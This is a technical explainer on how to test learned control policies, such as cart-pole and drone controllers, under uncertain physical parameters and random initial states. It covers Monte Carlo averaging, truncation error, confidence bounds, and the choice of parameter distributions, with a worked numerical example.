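# Testing Learned Controllers under Uncertain Parameters and Random Initial States

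## What does it mean to test a controller under uncertainty?

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a physical system into commands for it. Thermostats and aircraft autopilots are controllers. Engineers have traditionally derived such rules by hand from the equations of motion. A training algorithm produces a learned controller, or policy, by running the system many times, usually in a computer simulation, and adjusting the rule until it scores well. The result is often a neural network with thousands of weights, and nobody can tell from the weights how it will behave on a machine somewhat heavier than the simulated one. Testers therefore simulate the controller many more times, drawing the machine's uncertain properties and starting condition from probability distributions, and average the scores.

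### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is a pole balanced on a cart. In *Cart Pole*, from the Gymnasium software library for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), the pole is hinged on top of a cart that runs on a frictionless track. At each time step the controller receives the state, which consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each push changes the state, and the new state determines the next push, so one cannot study the controller apart from the cart. Engineers call the controller and cart running together the closed loop, and one run of it is a rollout.

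Every rollout starts from an initial state, written x0. Gymnasium draws each of its four numbers uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05, so the pole begins nearly upright but leans a little differently each time. The rollout ends when the pole tilts by more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each step earns a reward of 1, and the total is the rollout's score, called its utility. Because the utility cannot exceed 500, a controller that holds the pole within one degree scores the same as one that lets it swing to eleven, if both last all 500 steps.

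Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) score the same task in a second way in *safe-control-gym*, a suite of simulated systems for comparing controllers. Their utility is the negative of a cost, which is a weighted sum of the squared distance of the state from its target and the squared effort of the pushes. The suite also lets a tester make the machine itself uncertain by drawing the cart's mass, the pole's mass and the pole's length at random. Such quantities are called parameters and written θ. Each stays fixed during a run, but the tester does not know its exact value.

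The equations of motion show why the mass matters. For a nearly upright pole of length 2l, tilted by a small angle φ, on a cart that receives a push F, the equations that Yuan and colleagues use reduce to

φ″ ≈ [g·φ − F/(m_c + m_p)] / [l·(4/3 − m_p/(m_c + m_p))]

where φ″ is the pole's angular acceleration, g is gravity, and m_c and m_p are the masses of cart and pole. *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Policies with L1 Adaptive Control* (2021) starts from a cart and a pole of 0.5 kg each and tests a learned controller on carts of up to 5 kg. Put into the formula, a cart of 5 kg instead of 0.5 kg cuts the effect of a given push to about an eighth, while the effect of gravity on a tilted pole falls by only a third. A policy that learned on the light cart how hard to push will push much too gently on the heavy one.

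The controller normally has no direct access to θ. *A Benchmark Comparison of Learned Control Policies for Agile Quadrotor Flight*, a 2022 study of learned drone controllers, uses the usual setup. At the start of each rollout, the simulator draws the drone's physical parameters uniformly around their nominal values, which are the values in the designer's model. The policy receives the drone's state and the path it should follow. Only a second network, which helps with training, receives the errors in mass, inertia and drag.

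### Parameters, disturbances and the meaning of the distribution

Disturbances such as gusts of wind, sensor noise and motor jitter also make a rollout unpredictable. The simulator typically draws a random disturbance afresh at every step, but it draws a parameter only once per rollout. Yuan and colleagues list random masses and random initial states separately from noise on the pushes, noise on the measurements and outside forces on the robot. The difference in timing affects the score because a cart that is too heavy stays too heavy at every step, so its effects build up over the run, whereas independent gusts partly cancel.

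Once the tester has fixed all these draws, nothing random remains. In *Probabilistic performance validation of deep learning-based robust NMPC controllers*, Karg, Alamo and Lucia (2021) show this for a neural network that steers a towing kite. Given the controller and a simulator, the initial state, the controller's initial estimate of that state and the sequence of disturbances determine the entire trajectory. Any single number computed from the trajectory can then serve as a performance indicator. They list the average cost, the average violation of a constraint and the largest violation along the run. For a system with uncertain parameters, the utility is likewise a deterministic function U(θ, x0, w), where w is the whole sequence of disturbances.

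The distribution of θ can describe variation across machines or uncertainty about one machine, and testers do not always say which. Ryan and Stengel's conference paper *Stochastic Stability and Performance Robustness of Linear Multivariable Systems* (1990) lists several reasons why a real system departs from its model, including wear, manufacturing differences and errors in estimating the parameters. Manufacturing differences are real variation across many machines. An estimation error concerns one machine, whose mass, for example, has a definite value that nobody has measured well enough. The formula for the average is the same in both cases, but more data about one robot can narrow the uncertainty about that robot without making the next robots from the factory any more alike. *BayesSim* (2019) applies this by using data from the real system to infer a distribution over the simulator's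 parameters, then training a policy for the best average return over that distribution.

Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, point out that uncertain parameters need not be random, since an analyst may treat them as random simply to sample them. In that case, the probabilities describe the test, and a failure rate of 2% means that the controller fails in 2% of the chosen test volume, not necessarily on 2% of machines.

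### Four summaries of the same rollouts

The expected utility of a controller is the mean of U over everything uncertain:

V = E[U(θ, x0, w)]

with θ, x0 and w drawn from their distributions. Training often aims at this same quantity. In domain randomization, the practice of training a policy on many simulated systems with randomly drawn parameters, the goal is to maximize the expected return over the distribution of those parameters, as *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review of the field, sets out. A controller for damping vibration in a vehicle's drivetrain offers a recent instance. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the simulator as a family of systems, draws one member for each training episode, and judges a policy by its average return over the family. A wider distribution covers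 larger errors in the model, but it makes learning harder and can make the policy more cautious. In a test, as opposed to training, the policy no longer changes and the draws are new.

A tester can report three other numbers instead of the mean. The simplest is the utility at nominal parameters, where the tester sets θ to a single best guess and averages only over initial states and disturbances. The worst case is the lowest utility over every parameter and initial state in a stated set, however improbable. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the mean and the worst case. It is the mean utility over a stated worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%.

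Suppose that a cart-pole controller balances the pole for the full 500 steps on 95% of carts, including the nominal cart, and drops it after 20 steps on the remaining 5%. Its nominal utility is 500 and its expected utility is 476. The CVaR at 5% and the worst-case utility are both 20. Reporting only the nominal utility would hide the failures, while reporting only the expected utility would make them look like a slight loss of quality on every cart.

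The choice of summary depends partly on what one is willing to assume. The mean and the CVaR require a probability distribution, while the worst case requires only a set of possible values. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* (Nguyen-Le and Matni, 2026) describes the corresponding divide in controller design. Robust control, the older tradition, designs for the worst case and has theoretical guarantees, but its controllers are often overcautious. Domain randomization minimizes the average cost. It is easy to implement and parallelizes well, but it largely lacks such guarantees.

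### Averaging by simulation

An expected utility is an integral over all parameters, initial states and disturbances, and for a realistic system nobody can solve it with pen and paper. Simple Monte Carlo averaging replaces the integral with a sample. The tester draws N independent combinations of θ, x0 and w, simulates one rollout for each, and computes

V̂ = (1/N) · (U_1 + U_2 + … + U_N)

If each U_i is 1 when the specification fails and 0 otherwise, the same average estimates the probability of failure. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013) use it this way in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* and stress that the estimate is random, because a different sample would give a different value. The mean of the estimate over all possible samples is V. Its typical error, called the standard error, is σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the utility across rollouts. Halving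 the error therefore requires four times as many rollouts.

This way of testing entered control engineering as stochastic robustness analysis, which Robert Stengel and Laura Ryan, later Laura Ryan Ray, developed at Princeton around 1990. Stengel had introduced its central quantity, the probability of instability, in a 1980 paper on Space Shuttle flight control. In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems*, a 1989 conference paper, Stengel and Ryan draw the parameters at random, compute the eigenvalues of the closed loop for each draw, and calculate the share of draws with at least one eigenvalue whose real part is positive, which means a motion that grows instead of dying out. The journal version, *Stochastic robustness of linear time-invariant control systems* (1991), gives confidence intervals for that share, and Ray and Stengel's *A monte carlo approach to the analysis of control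 system robustness* treats performance alongside stability. Stengel and Ryan were dissatisfied with the deterministic methods of the time, which guaranteed stability for every parameter in a set but whose bounds they judged often too conservative and only weakly related to the physical parameters. Exact worst-case answers were mostly impractical to compute. Many such problems are NP-hard, as Chen and Zhou recall in a text first submitted in 1997, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time once the problem grows large. Alamo and colleagues describe two alternatives. One can relax the problem into an easier one and risk an overcautious answer, or one can assume a probability distribution, sample from it, and accept a guarantee that is itself only probable. Calafiore, Dabbene and Tempo, in *A Survey of Randomized Algorithms for Control Synthesis and Performance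 Verification*, found sampling attractive because it avoids the trade-off between computing effort and conservatism.

In an early application, the result depended strongly on the choice of indicator. Ryan and Stengel tested a controller for a flexible robot arm with 14 uncertain parameters. They varied the arm's length and inertia by up to 2% and the other parameters by up to 25%, all with uniform distributions. None of 50,000 draws was unstable, but in 1.47% of them the eigenvalues lay outside the region set for acceptable speed and damping. They also simulated 500 responses to a command to move the tip by 4.8 cm, and 18.4% of these left the band of acceptable trajectories (95% confidence interval 15.1% to 22.1%).

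Stengel and Ryan acknowledged the limits of coverage. With ten parameters and ten values for each, a full grid requires ten billion evaluations, and 10,000 random draws correspond to a grid with fewer than three values per parameter. This sparse coverage matters when searching for a small bad region in the parameter space, but much less when estimating the mean, because the standard error σ/√N contains no term for the number of parameters.

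### A worked example

A system with a single state variable is simple enough to give all four summaries exactly. Let the state x develop according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t)

where u is the control input and a is the uncertain parameter, uniform on the interval from 1.0 to 1.89. Without control the state would never shrink, and at the upper end it would nearly double at each step. Suppose that training has produced the rule u = −0.9x. The initial state x0 follows a standard normal distribution, there are no disturbances, and the cost of a rollout is the sum of x² over all time. Utility is the cost with its sign reversed, so high costs are bad.

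Substituting the rule gives x(t+1) = c·x(t) with c = a − 0.9, which is uniform on the interval from 0.1 to 0.99. After t steps the state is cᵗ·x0, and the cost is a geometric series:

x0²·(1 + c² + c⁴ + …) = x0²/(1 − c²)

Since x0 is a standard normal variable, the mean of x0² is 1, so the cost averaged over initial states is 1/(1 − c²). The four summaries follow from this expression.

| Summary | Calculation | Cost |
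|---|---|---|
| Nominal (midpoint, a = 1.445) | 1/(1 − 0.545²) | 1.42 |
| Mean over a | (artanh 0.99 − artanh 0.1)/0.89 | 2.86 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of parameters | (artanh 0.99 − artanh 0.9455)/0.0445 | 19.3 |
| Worst parameter (a = 1.89) | 1/(1 − 0.99²) | 50.3 |

The inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, appears because it is the integral of 1/(1 − c²). The mean is the integral over the whole interval of c, divided by the interval's length, 0.89. The worst 5% of parameters lie at the top of the interval, from 0.9455 to 0.99, a length of 0.0445.

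The mean cost is twice the nominal cost, although the nominal parameter is at the midpoint of the range. The cost curve bends upward, so parameters above the midpoint raise the mean more than those below it lower it. About 21% of parameter values give a cost above the mean, and the worst 5% account for a third of the mean. If a varies across a fleet, the average cost per machine is 2.86, and the worst 5% of machines average 19.3. A single machine with an unknown a has one expected cost, somewhere between 1.01 and 50.3, and a few measurements might show what it is.

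The CVaR and the worst case in the table are taken over parameters only, after averaging over initial states. A worst case over x0 as well would be infinite, because a normal distribution is unbounded. A CVaR over individual rollouts would be finite but higher than 19.3, because the worst rollouts combine a bad parameter with a large initial state.

A tester without the formula would have to simulate. The standard deviation of the cost from one rollout to the next is 8.93, three times the mean, so an average over 100 rollouts has a standard error of 0.89 and an average over 10,000 has one of 0.09. (A real simulation must also stop after finitely many steps, which adds an error of its own.)

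The example also shows how much it matters whether a is treated as a parameter or a disturbance. If the simulator drew a new a at every step instead of once per rollout, the mean of x² would be multiplied by E[c²] = 0.363 at each step, and the expected cost would be 1/(1 − 0.363) = 1.57. When a stays fixed within each run, the expected cost is 2.86. A programmer who mistakenly put the random draw inside the time loop would report little more than half the true cost, because no simulated machine would keep a bad value of a for long.

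The range of a ends at 1.89, just below the stability boundary at a = 1.9, where c reaches 1 and the state no longer decays. Nguyen-Le and Matni observe that, for linear systems in general, the cost rises to infinity at the boundary between stable and unstable control. If the range ended at 1.90 instead, the nominal cost would rise only from 1.42 to 1.43, but the mean, the CVaR and the worst case would all be infinite. Any finite sample of rollouts would still almost surely have a finite average cost.

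## How is expected long-run utility estimated from finite simulations?

A tester may want to know how well a controller holds a reactor at temperature, or keeps a robot walking, over unlimited time, but every simulation has to stop. The estimate V̂ differs from the expected utility V because each rollout leaves out whatever would have happened after its last step, and because the average covers only N draws of the parameters, initial states and disturbances. More rollouts reduce the second error but not the first. A million rollouts of 50 steps each give a very precise estimate of the 50-step utility, which may still be far from the long-run utility.

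### Discounted rewards

Reinforcement learning usually keeps an infinite sum finite by discounting. The reward at step t counts with weight γᵗ, where γ is a number slightly below 1. If no reward is larger than r_max in size, the rewards after the first H steps can add at most

γ^H·r_max + γ^(H+1)·r_max + … = γ^H·r_max/(1 − γ)

The full discounted sum of rewards is at most r_max/(1 − γ), so stopping after H steps causes an error of at most γ^H times this maximum. The factor γ^H first falls below 1% at H = 44 for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999. The required run length therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) gives the general rule that an error of ε requires a run length of order log(1/ε)/(1 − γ).

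The 1% is relative to the largest possible utility, so if a controller earns only a tenth of that maximum, the same bound allows an error of 10% of its score. A tester with γ = 0.99 needs 917 steps to bring the error below a hundredth of the maximum reward for a single step.

Longer runs also mean fewer runs for the same total number of simulated steps. A total of 100,000 steps allows 217 runs of 459 steps or 1,000 runs of 100. Poiani and colleagues propose mixing the lengths. Their estimator averages the reward at each step t over the runs that reach it, multiplies the average by γᵗ, and adds up the results. It is unbiased for the utility up to the longest run length, provided that at least one run reaches that length and the tester fixes all lengths in advance. Early rewards have more weight, so the schedule that nearly minimizes the estimator's worst-case error bound makes the number of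 runs that reach step t fall roughly in proportion to γᵗ.

A schedule of run lengths fixed in advance can work badly for a particular system. In *Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Policy Evaluation*, Poiani, Metelli and colleagues (2024) point out that if the only reward comes at the last step, every shortened run is wasted, and if it comes at the first step, every later step is wasted. They show that the variance of the estimate is a sum of one term per step. Each term is the variance of that step's discounted reward plus twice the sum of its covariances with all later discounted rewards, all divided by the number of runs that reached the step. Uncertain parameters make these covariances large, because a cart that is too heavy lowers the reward at every step of its run. Their algorithm estimates the variances and covariances from a first batch of runs and uses them to choose the lengths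 of later runs. Adaptive schedules like this bias the estimate, but the bias vanishes as the budget grows if enough runs still continue to full length.

### Truncation without discounting

The worked example has no discount factor. Its cost shrinks by itself, because the state contracts by a factor c = a − 0.9 at each step. After H steps the cost, averaged over initial states, is

(1 − c^(2H))/(1 − c²)

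so c² plays the role of γ, except that it differs from machine to machine and the tester does not know it. At the midpoint of the range, a = 1.445, four steps already capture 99% of the cost. At a = 1.89 the same accuracy takes 230 steps. Stopping every rollout after 50 steps has the following effect on the four summaries.

| Summary | Full cost | Cost after 50 steps | Share missing |
|---|---|---|---|
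| Nominal (a = 1.445) | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0% |
| Mean over a | 2.86 | 2.74 | 4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% of parameters | 19.3 | 16.9 | 13% |
| Worst parameter (a = 1.89) | 50.3 | 31.9 | 37% |

Truncation therefore distorts the scores of bad parameters most. Their errors die out slowly, which is what makes them bad and also why much of their penalty accumulates late. A tester who checks the run length on the nominal system, sees the score settle after a handful of steps, and then uses 50 steps for every draw will underestimate how badly the controller performs in the cases the test was meant to find. It is safer to rerun the worst draws of a first batch for several times as long and see whether their scores still change.

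### Average reward

When continuing disturbances keep a process from ever settling, its total undiscounted cost is infinite, so testers use the average cost per step instead. Nguyen-Le and Matni define their objective by taking the long-run average of a quadratic cost for each system and then the mean of those averages over random systems.

The worked example fits if we add an independent standard normal disturbance w(t) at every step, so that x(t+1) = c·x(t) + w(t), and start at x0 = 0. The expected cost at step t is then (1 − c^(2t))/(1 − c²), which approaches 1/(1 − c²) from below. The long-run average cost of the disturbed system therefore equals the total cost of the undisturbed one, which is 50.3 at a = 1.89 and 1.42 at the midpoint.

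The climb from zero is the initial transient, and it biases the average. At a = 1.89, the expected average is 28.4 over the first 100 steps and still only 47.7 over the first 1,000. The standard remedy is to discard a warm-up period. After 200 steps the expected cost is within 2% of its final value, so an average that starts there has almost no bias. At the midpoint the transient lasts only about four steps, so the required warm-up length again depends on the bad parameters.

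A second difficulty is that successive costs within a run are autocorrelated. At a = 1.89, the costs of neighbouring steps have a correlation of c² = 0.98. This multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + c²)/(1 − c²), or about 100, compared with independent observations, so a run of 10,000 steps estimates the average only as precisely as about 100 independent observations would. Applying the formula σ/√N to the 10,000 costs would give a standard error of 0.71, when the true one is 7.1.

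The method of batch means corrects for this. The tester divides the run after the warm-up into consecutive blocks, averages each block, and computes the standard error from the block averages as if they were independent. Each block must be much longer than the time over which the costs stay correlated. In the example, 20 blocks of 500 steps give a standard error of about 6.7, close to the true value. With 200 blocks of 50 steps, neighbouring blocks still have a correlation of 0.54, and the method gives about 4.3.

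Batch means describe only one machine, because θ stays fixed throughout a run. The run's average converges to the long-run average cost for that θ, and extending the run gives no information about other values. Averaging over the uncertainty distribution requires a separate run for each draw of θ. Each run then gives one average, and these averages are independent, so the ordinary standard error across runs is correct despite the autocorrelation within them. Each run also needs its own warm-up.

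### Scores on unfinished runs

To guarantee a lower bound on long-run utility, a tester has to know how the score of an unfinished run relates to its final score. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026), which uses such bounds as one layer of a certificate for unseen tasks, requires that for every run and every stopping time, the score of the part simulated so far not exceed the score of the full run. The mean of the partial scores is then at most V, so any lower confidence bound on that mean is also a lower confidence bound on V.

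Discounted sums of non-negative rewards meet the condition because further steps can only add to them. A score of 1 for ever reaching a target and 0 otherwise also meets it. Many control objectives do not. In the worked example, the utility is the negative of a cost, and at a = 1.89 the partial utility after 50 steps is −31.9, which is higher than the full utility of −50.3. A score of 1 for never hitting an obstacle also fails the condition, since a run that has avoided obstacles so far may still hit one later. An average reward can rise or fall after the simulation stops.

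Some such condition is unavoidable if rollouts are the only evidence. Two systems can behave identically for the first H steps and differ completely afterwards, and no number of H-step rollouts can tell them apart. Schnitzer and colleagues accordingly regard their condition as the minimal one for arbitrary scores on infinite runs. They also show how to repair the discounted return when rewards can be negative but never fall below a known r_min. The tester assumes the worst about every step not simulated and adds

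γ^H·r_min/(1 − γ)

to the partial score. With γ = 0.99 and r_min = −1, this subtracts 36.6 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 459. Their alternative is to add |r_min| to every reward so that none is negative. Over an infinite run this raises every score by the same constant, and once one subtracts that constant again the two repairs give the same bound. In tasks that end early on failure, such as the cart-pole, a shift of the rewards needs more care, because a longer run collects the extra amount more often and the ranking of controllers can change.

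Neither repair works for the cost in the worked example, which is undiscounted and has no upper limit. Knowledge of the system can instead bound the cost that the simulation leaves out. If the tester knows that c never exceeds 0.99, the cost after step 50 is at most 50.3 times the square of the state at that step. At a = 1.89 with x0 = 1, this adds 18.4 to the 31.9 already counted, giving the full 50.3. The guarantee then depends on the assumed limit for c as well as on the simulations.

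### Confidence intervals for the mean

A confidence interval quantifies the error from finite sampling. A procedure has 95% confidence if, over many repetitions of the whole test, at least 95% of the intervals it produces contain the true mean. All the methods below require independent draws. Ten rollouts on each of 100 carts are not 1,000 independent draws of cart and rollout, because each group of ten shares a cart.

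The textbook method treats the sample average V̂ as normally distributed. With sample standard deviation s, a one-sided 95% lower bound is V̂ − 1.645·s/√N. This requires a finite variance and a sample large enough for the central limit theorem to be accurate, and it may not be possible to tell from the sample whether it is large enough. For example, the cart-pole controller that scores 500 on 95% of carts and 20 on the rest has a mean score of 476. In 36% of tests with 20 rollouts, no failure occurs, so s is zero and the lower bound is 500, which is above the true mean.

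Hoeffding's inequality works at every sample size but requires known limits u_min and u_max on the utility. With confidence 1 − δ, the mean is at least

V̂ − (u_max − u_min)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N))

The bound ignores how the scores are spread between the limits, so it is as wide for a very consistent controller as for an erratic one. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Schnitzer and colleagues use for simulated walking and running robots, has the same requirements but replaces most of the dependence on the range with the observed spread:

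V̂ − √(2s²·ln(2/δ)/N) − 7(u_max − u_min)·ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1))

The last term shrinks as 1/N and soon becomes negligible, but in small samples it can dominate.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, obtain tighter intervals from an imaginary betting game. The method rescales the utilities X to lie between 0 and 1. For each candidate value m of the mean, a gambler starts with one unit of money and bets a fraction λ on each new rollout, which multiplies the money by 1 + λ(X − m). If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% confidence set contains every m for which the money has stayed below 20 units. The gambler may change λ between rollouts, using only earlier results. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023),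 the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of this scheme with particular bets.

Suppose exactly 5% of the sampled rollouts for the cart-pole controller fail. With limits of 0 and 500, the 95% confidence lower bound on the mean is then below the sample average of 476 by the following amounts.

| Method | 100 rollouts | 1,000 rollouts | 10,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 17.3 | 5.4 | 1.7 |
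| Hoeffding | 61.2 | 19.4 | 6.1 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 72.0 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Betting, λ fixed at 0.5 | 37.9 | 10.8 | 8.1 |

The normal approximation gives the smallest margin in every case because it is the only method with no guarantee at a finite sample size. The crude fixed bet does better than the other two methods up to 1,000 rollouts but worse at 10,000, where the remaining candidates for m are so close to the true value that a stake of 0.5 is too large. A stake of 0.12 would reduce the margin at 10,000 rollouts from 8.1 to 2.7. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas therefore focus largely on strategies that adjust the stake automatically, and in their simulations these clearly outperform both Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals.

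With a betting interval, a tester may also check the result after every rollout and stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, because the gambler's money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The other three formulas hold only for a sample size chosen beforehand.

Testers can compare the truncation error and the sampling error before a test begins. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and 1,000 runs of 459 steps, truncation lowers the utility estimate by at most 1 unit, while the Hoeffding margin for sampling error is 3.8. Adding runs would therefore improve such a test more than lengthening them.

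### How often the intervals are wrong

Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, examined how much the choice of interval matters in practice. Statistical model checking uses random simulation to estimate probabilities and expected rewards in a formal model of a system. They call a procedure sound if its intervals contain the true value at least as often as stated. Only two of the eleven tools they surveyed had a sound method for expected rewards, and both used it only where an upper limit on the reward was obvious.

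They then measured how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true value on 44 benchmark problems, with 1,000 simulated runs per interval and 5,000 repetitions of each test. The normal interval contained it 94.6% of the time on average and 90.8% on its worst problem, and was significantly below 95% on 10 of the 44. A popular stopping rule, which adds runs until the normal interval is narrow enough, was significantly below 95% on 16 and dropped to 72.3% on one. Hoeffding intervals never fell below 95%, but they were so conservative that they practically always contained the true value, and when the tester set the precision instead of the number of runs, 39 of the 44 problems exceeded the ten-minute time limit.

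On ordinary problems, the normal interval is only slightly overconfident, but it can fail badly when a rare event contributes most of the mean. Budde and colleagues built a small example in which the mean reward of 1 comes from a path with probability 1/1,000. With 500 runs, the nominal 95% interval contained the true mean only about 39% of the time, which is the chance that the rare path occurs at least once. The same problem can arise when a controller rarely fails but loses a lot of utility when it does. The benchmark problems were probabilistic models with discrete states, so the percentages may not apply to learned controllers.

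For a fixed number of runs, the recommended interval is based on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits, with probability at least 1 − δ, how far the observed distribution of scores from N runs can be from the true one. To get the lower bound, the tester replaces the highest scores, a share √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of the total, with the lowest possible score and averages again. For the upper bound, the tester replaces the same share of the lowest scores with the highest possible score. This interval is never wider than the two-sided Hoeffding interval and at best half as wide. On the benchmarks, the Hoeffding intervals were on average 1.72 times as wide. The improvement is greatest when the known limits on the score are loose and few scores come near them. The cart-pole lower bound would be no better than Hoeffding's, because most of the scores are at the upper limit of 500.

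If scores have no upper limit, no method can give an upper confidence bound on their mean without further assumptions. Budde and colleagues illustrate this with an event of probability τ and value v/τ. The event adds v to the mean, however large v is, but a sample will almost certainly miss it if τ is small enough. A lower bound on the mean is still possible, because non-negative scores rule out rare, large negative values. The gap between their DKW lower bound and the true mean shrank by a factor of about 2.6 for every tenfold increase in the number of runs.

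This asymmetry makes rewards easier to work with than costs in a controller test. Sampling can supply the lower bound that the tester wants when the utility is a sum of non-negative rewards, but not the upper bound on the mean cost that the tester wants when the utility is a negative cost. Knowledge of the system can again help in principle. For a finite Markov chain, a model that jumps between states with fixed probabilities, Budde and colleagues use the number of states, the smallest transition probability and the largest reward to derive a cut-off beyond which the remaining reward is negligible. However, the cut-off is far too large to use, since a chain of five states can require more than 10⁸ blocks of five steps each.

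### When the mean is infinite

The worked example shows the difficulty with unbounded costs if the range of a extends to 1.90, because the mean cost is then infinite. Only the endpoint has infinite cost, but the probability that the cost at a random parameter exceeds a large level y falls only as about 0.56/y. Costs between 100 and 1,000 therefore contribute 1.28 to the mean, as do costs between 1,000 and 10,000 and those in every further tenfold range.

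The average of N rollouts therefore never settles as N grows. Its median over repeated tests is about 3.5 for 100 rollouts, 6.0 for 10,000 and 8.6 for a million. The average also jumps between these slow increases. However large the test, there is about a 43% chance that at least one rollout adds more than 1 to the final average by itself. The normal formula still produces confidence intervals because the sample standard deviation is always finite, but there is no finite mean for those intervals to contain.

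With a fixed run length, the simulation output can look normal even when the long-run mean cost does not exist. The cost of a 50-step rollout here is at most 50·x0², so the mean of the truncated cost exists and equals 3.15. A test with 10,000 such rollouts would give roughly that figure, with a standard error of about 0.1. The mean is 4.43 with 500 steps and 5.71 with 5,000. When the mean rises by a similar amount each time the runs become ten times longer, the long-run mean may not exist.

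Discounting makes the expected cost finite but changes the quantity being estimated. With γ = 0.99, the cost is at most 100 for every parameter in the range, and the mean is 3.23. The same discount factor also gives a finite cost to slightly unstable controllers, as long as c stays below about 1.005.

Quantiles are more robust. Extending the range from 1.89 to 1.90 barely changes the median cost over parameters, which here equals the nominal cost, and raises the 95th percentile only from 9.4 to 11.4. Confidence intervals for quantiles require neither a bounded cost nor a finite variance. For example, the interval from the 40th to the 61st smallest of 100 independent values contains the median with a probability of about 96%. A quantile suits a specification such as "95% of machines must cost less than 12". It is a poor guide to total losses because it stays the same whether the remaining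 5% cost 20 or 20 million. The CVaR does not help here because it is infinite too.

If losses add up, as they do for the owner of a fleet, a capped cost is usually the better target. Any cap makes the mean finite and supplies the known limits that Hoeffding, empirical Bernstein and betting intervals require. The cap needs a physical or financial reason, such as the price of a destroyed machine, because the mean depends on it. Capping the cost of each parameter at 100 gives a mean of 3.77, and capping it at 1,000 gives 5.05. The cart-pole task already has such limits built in.

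One can also report the near-unstable draws separately. When a is drawn uniformly between 1.0 and 1.90, c exceeds 0.99 in 1.1% of draws, and the mean cost of the other 98.9% is 2.86.

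## Which distributions should parameters and initial states be drawn from, and what if they are wrong?

More rollouts narrow a confidence interval, but they don't correct a distribution that doesn't match the machines in service. Lagoa and Barmish (2002), in *Distributionally Robust Monte Carlo Simulation*, give the example of a mass on a spring whose stiffness k lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Under a slowly varying force, the mass moves by about 1/k per unit of force. If k is uniform over the interval, the mean response is 2.31. If precise manufacturing gives k a normal distribution around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.01, the mean response is 2.00. A large enough simulation could estimate either mean to any desired precision, but a data sheet that states only the limits 0.2 and 0.8 is compatible with both distributions.

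### Where a parameter distribution comes from

A manufacturing tolerance gives a nominal value and limits, but not how values are distributed between those limits. For a capacitor with a nominal value of 50 microfarads and limits of 30 and 70, Lagoa and Barmish assume that errors in both directions are equally likely and that large errors are less likely than small ones. Many production processes fit these assumptions, but wear does not, because it usually pushes a parameter in one direction. The assumptions also fail when a supplier picks out the most accurate parts to sell at a higher price, since few of the remaining parts are near the nominal value.

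System identification fits a model's parameters to recorded motion of one machine. Its Bayesian form yields a posterior, a probability distribution over the parameters given the recordings. Suppose that recordings from one machine in the worked example give an estimate for a of 1.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The expected cost for that machine is then 2.01, compared with 2.86 when the tester knows only the range of a. Recordings often determine a combination of parameters much better than each parameter separately. For example, a cart's response to its motor depends on the ratio of motor strength to mass. The tester should then draw both values together from the posterior, because separate draws would vary a ratio that the recordings had already determined.

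Fleet data come from many machines in service. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) takes driving scenarios from the logs of earlier road tests and data-collection drives. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes no formula for the disturbances and computes its guarantees from a finite set of recorded ones. Recorded cases preserve the correlations between quantities, including ones a tester might not think to model. But a small sample can miss a rare variant of the machine, and any log describes only past conditions.

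Where there are no data, an engineer may give only the lowest and highest plausible values. The tester still has to choose the shape of the distribution, and usually makes it uniform. Karg and colleagues, for example, used uniform distributions for the kite's glide ratio and the mean wind speed.

### The argument for the uniform distribution

Barmish and Lagoa gave a mathematical reason for this habit in *The uniform distribution* (1997). They assume that the tester knows the limits of each parameter, that the parameters vary independently, that errors above and below the nominal value are equally likely, and that the probability density never rises with distance from the nominal value. Triangular distributions, normal distributions cut off at the limits, and the uniform distribution all fit these assumptions.

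The good set is the set of parameter values for which the controller meets its specification. If this set is symmetric about the nominal point and convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points, then the true pass rate under the uniform distribution is a lower bound on the true pass rate under every other distribution in the class.

The reason is easiest to see with one parameter, measured as an error from nominal. Any symmetric density that never rises away from the centre is a mixture of uniform densities on intervals from −t to t, just as a stepped pyramid is a stack of flat slabs. If the controller works for errors between −g and g, and the error is drawn uniformly from −t to t, the controller passes with probability 1 when t is below g and with probability g/t otherwise. This probability is lowest for the widest interval, and a mixture cannot give a lower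 one because its pass probability is a weighted average over its intervals.

Lagoa and Barmish applied the result to a polynomial with 12 uncertain coefficients whose roots determine whether a system is stable. Kharitonov's theorem, a classical worst-case theorem, guarantees stability as long as no coefficient is off by more than 0.021. They allowed errors of up to 0.03, about 40% above that limit, and estimated from a million uniform draws that the system remains stable with probability at least 99.69% under every distribution in the class.

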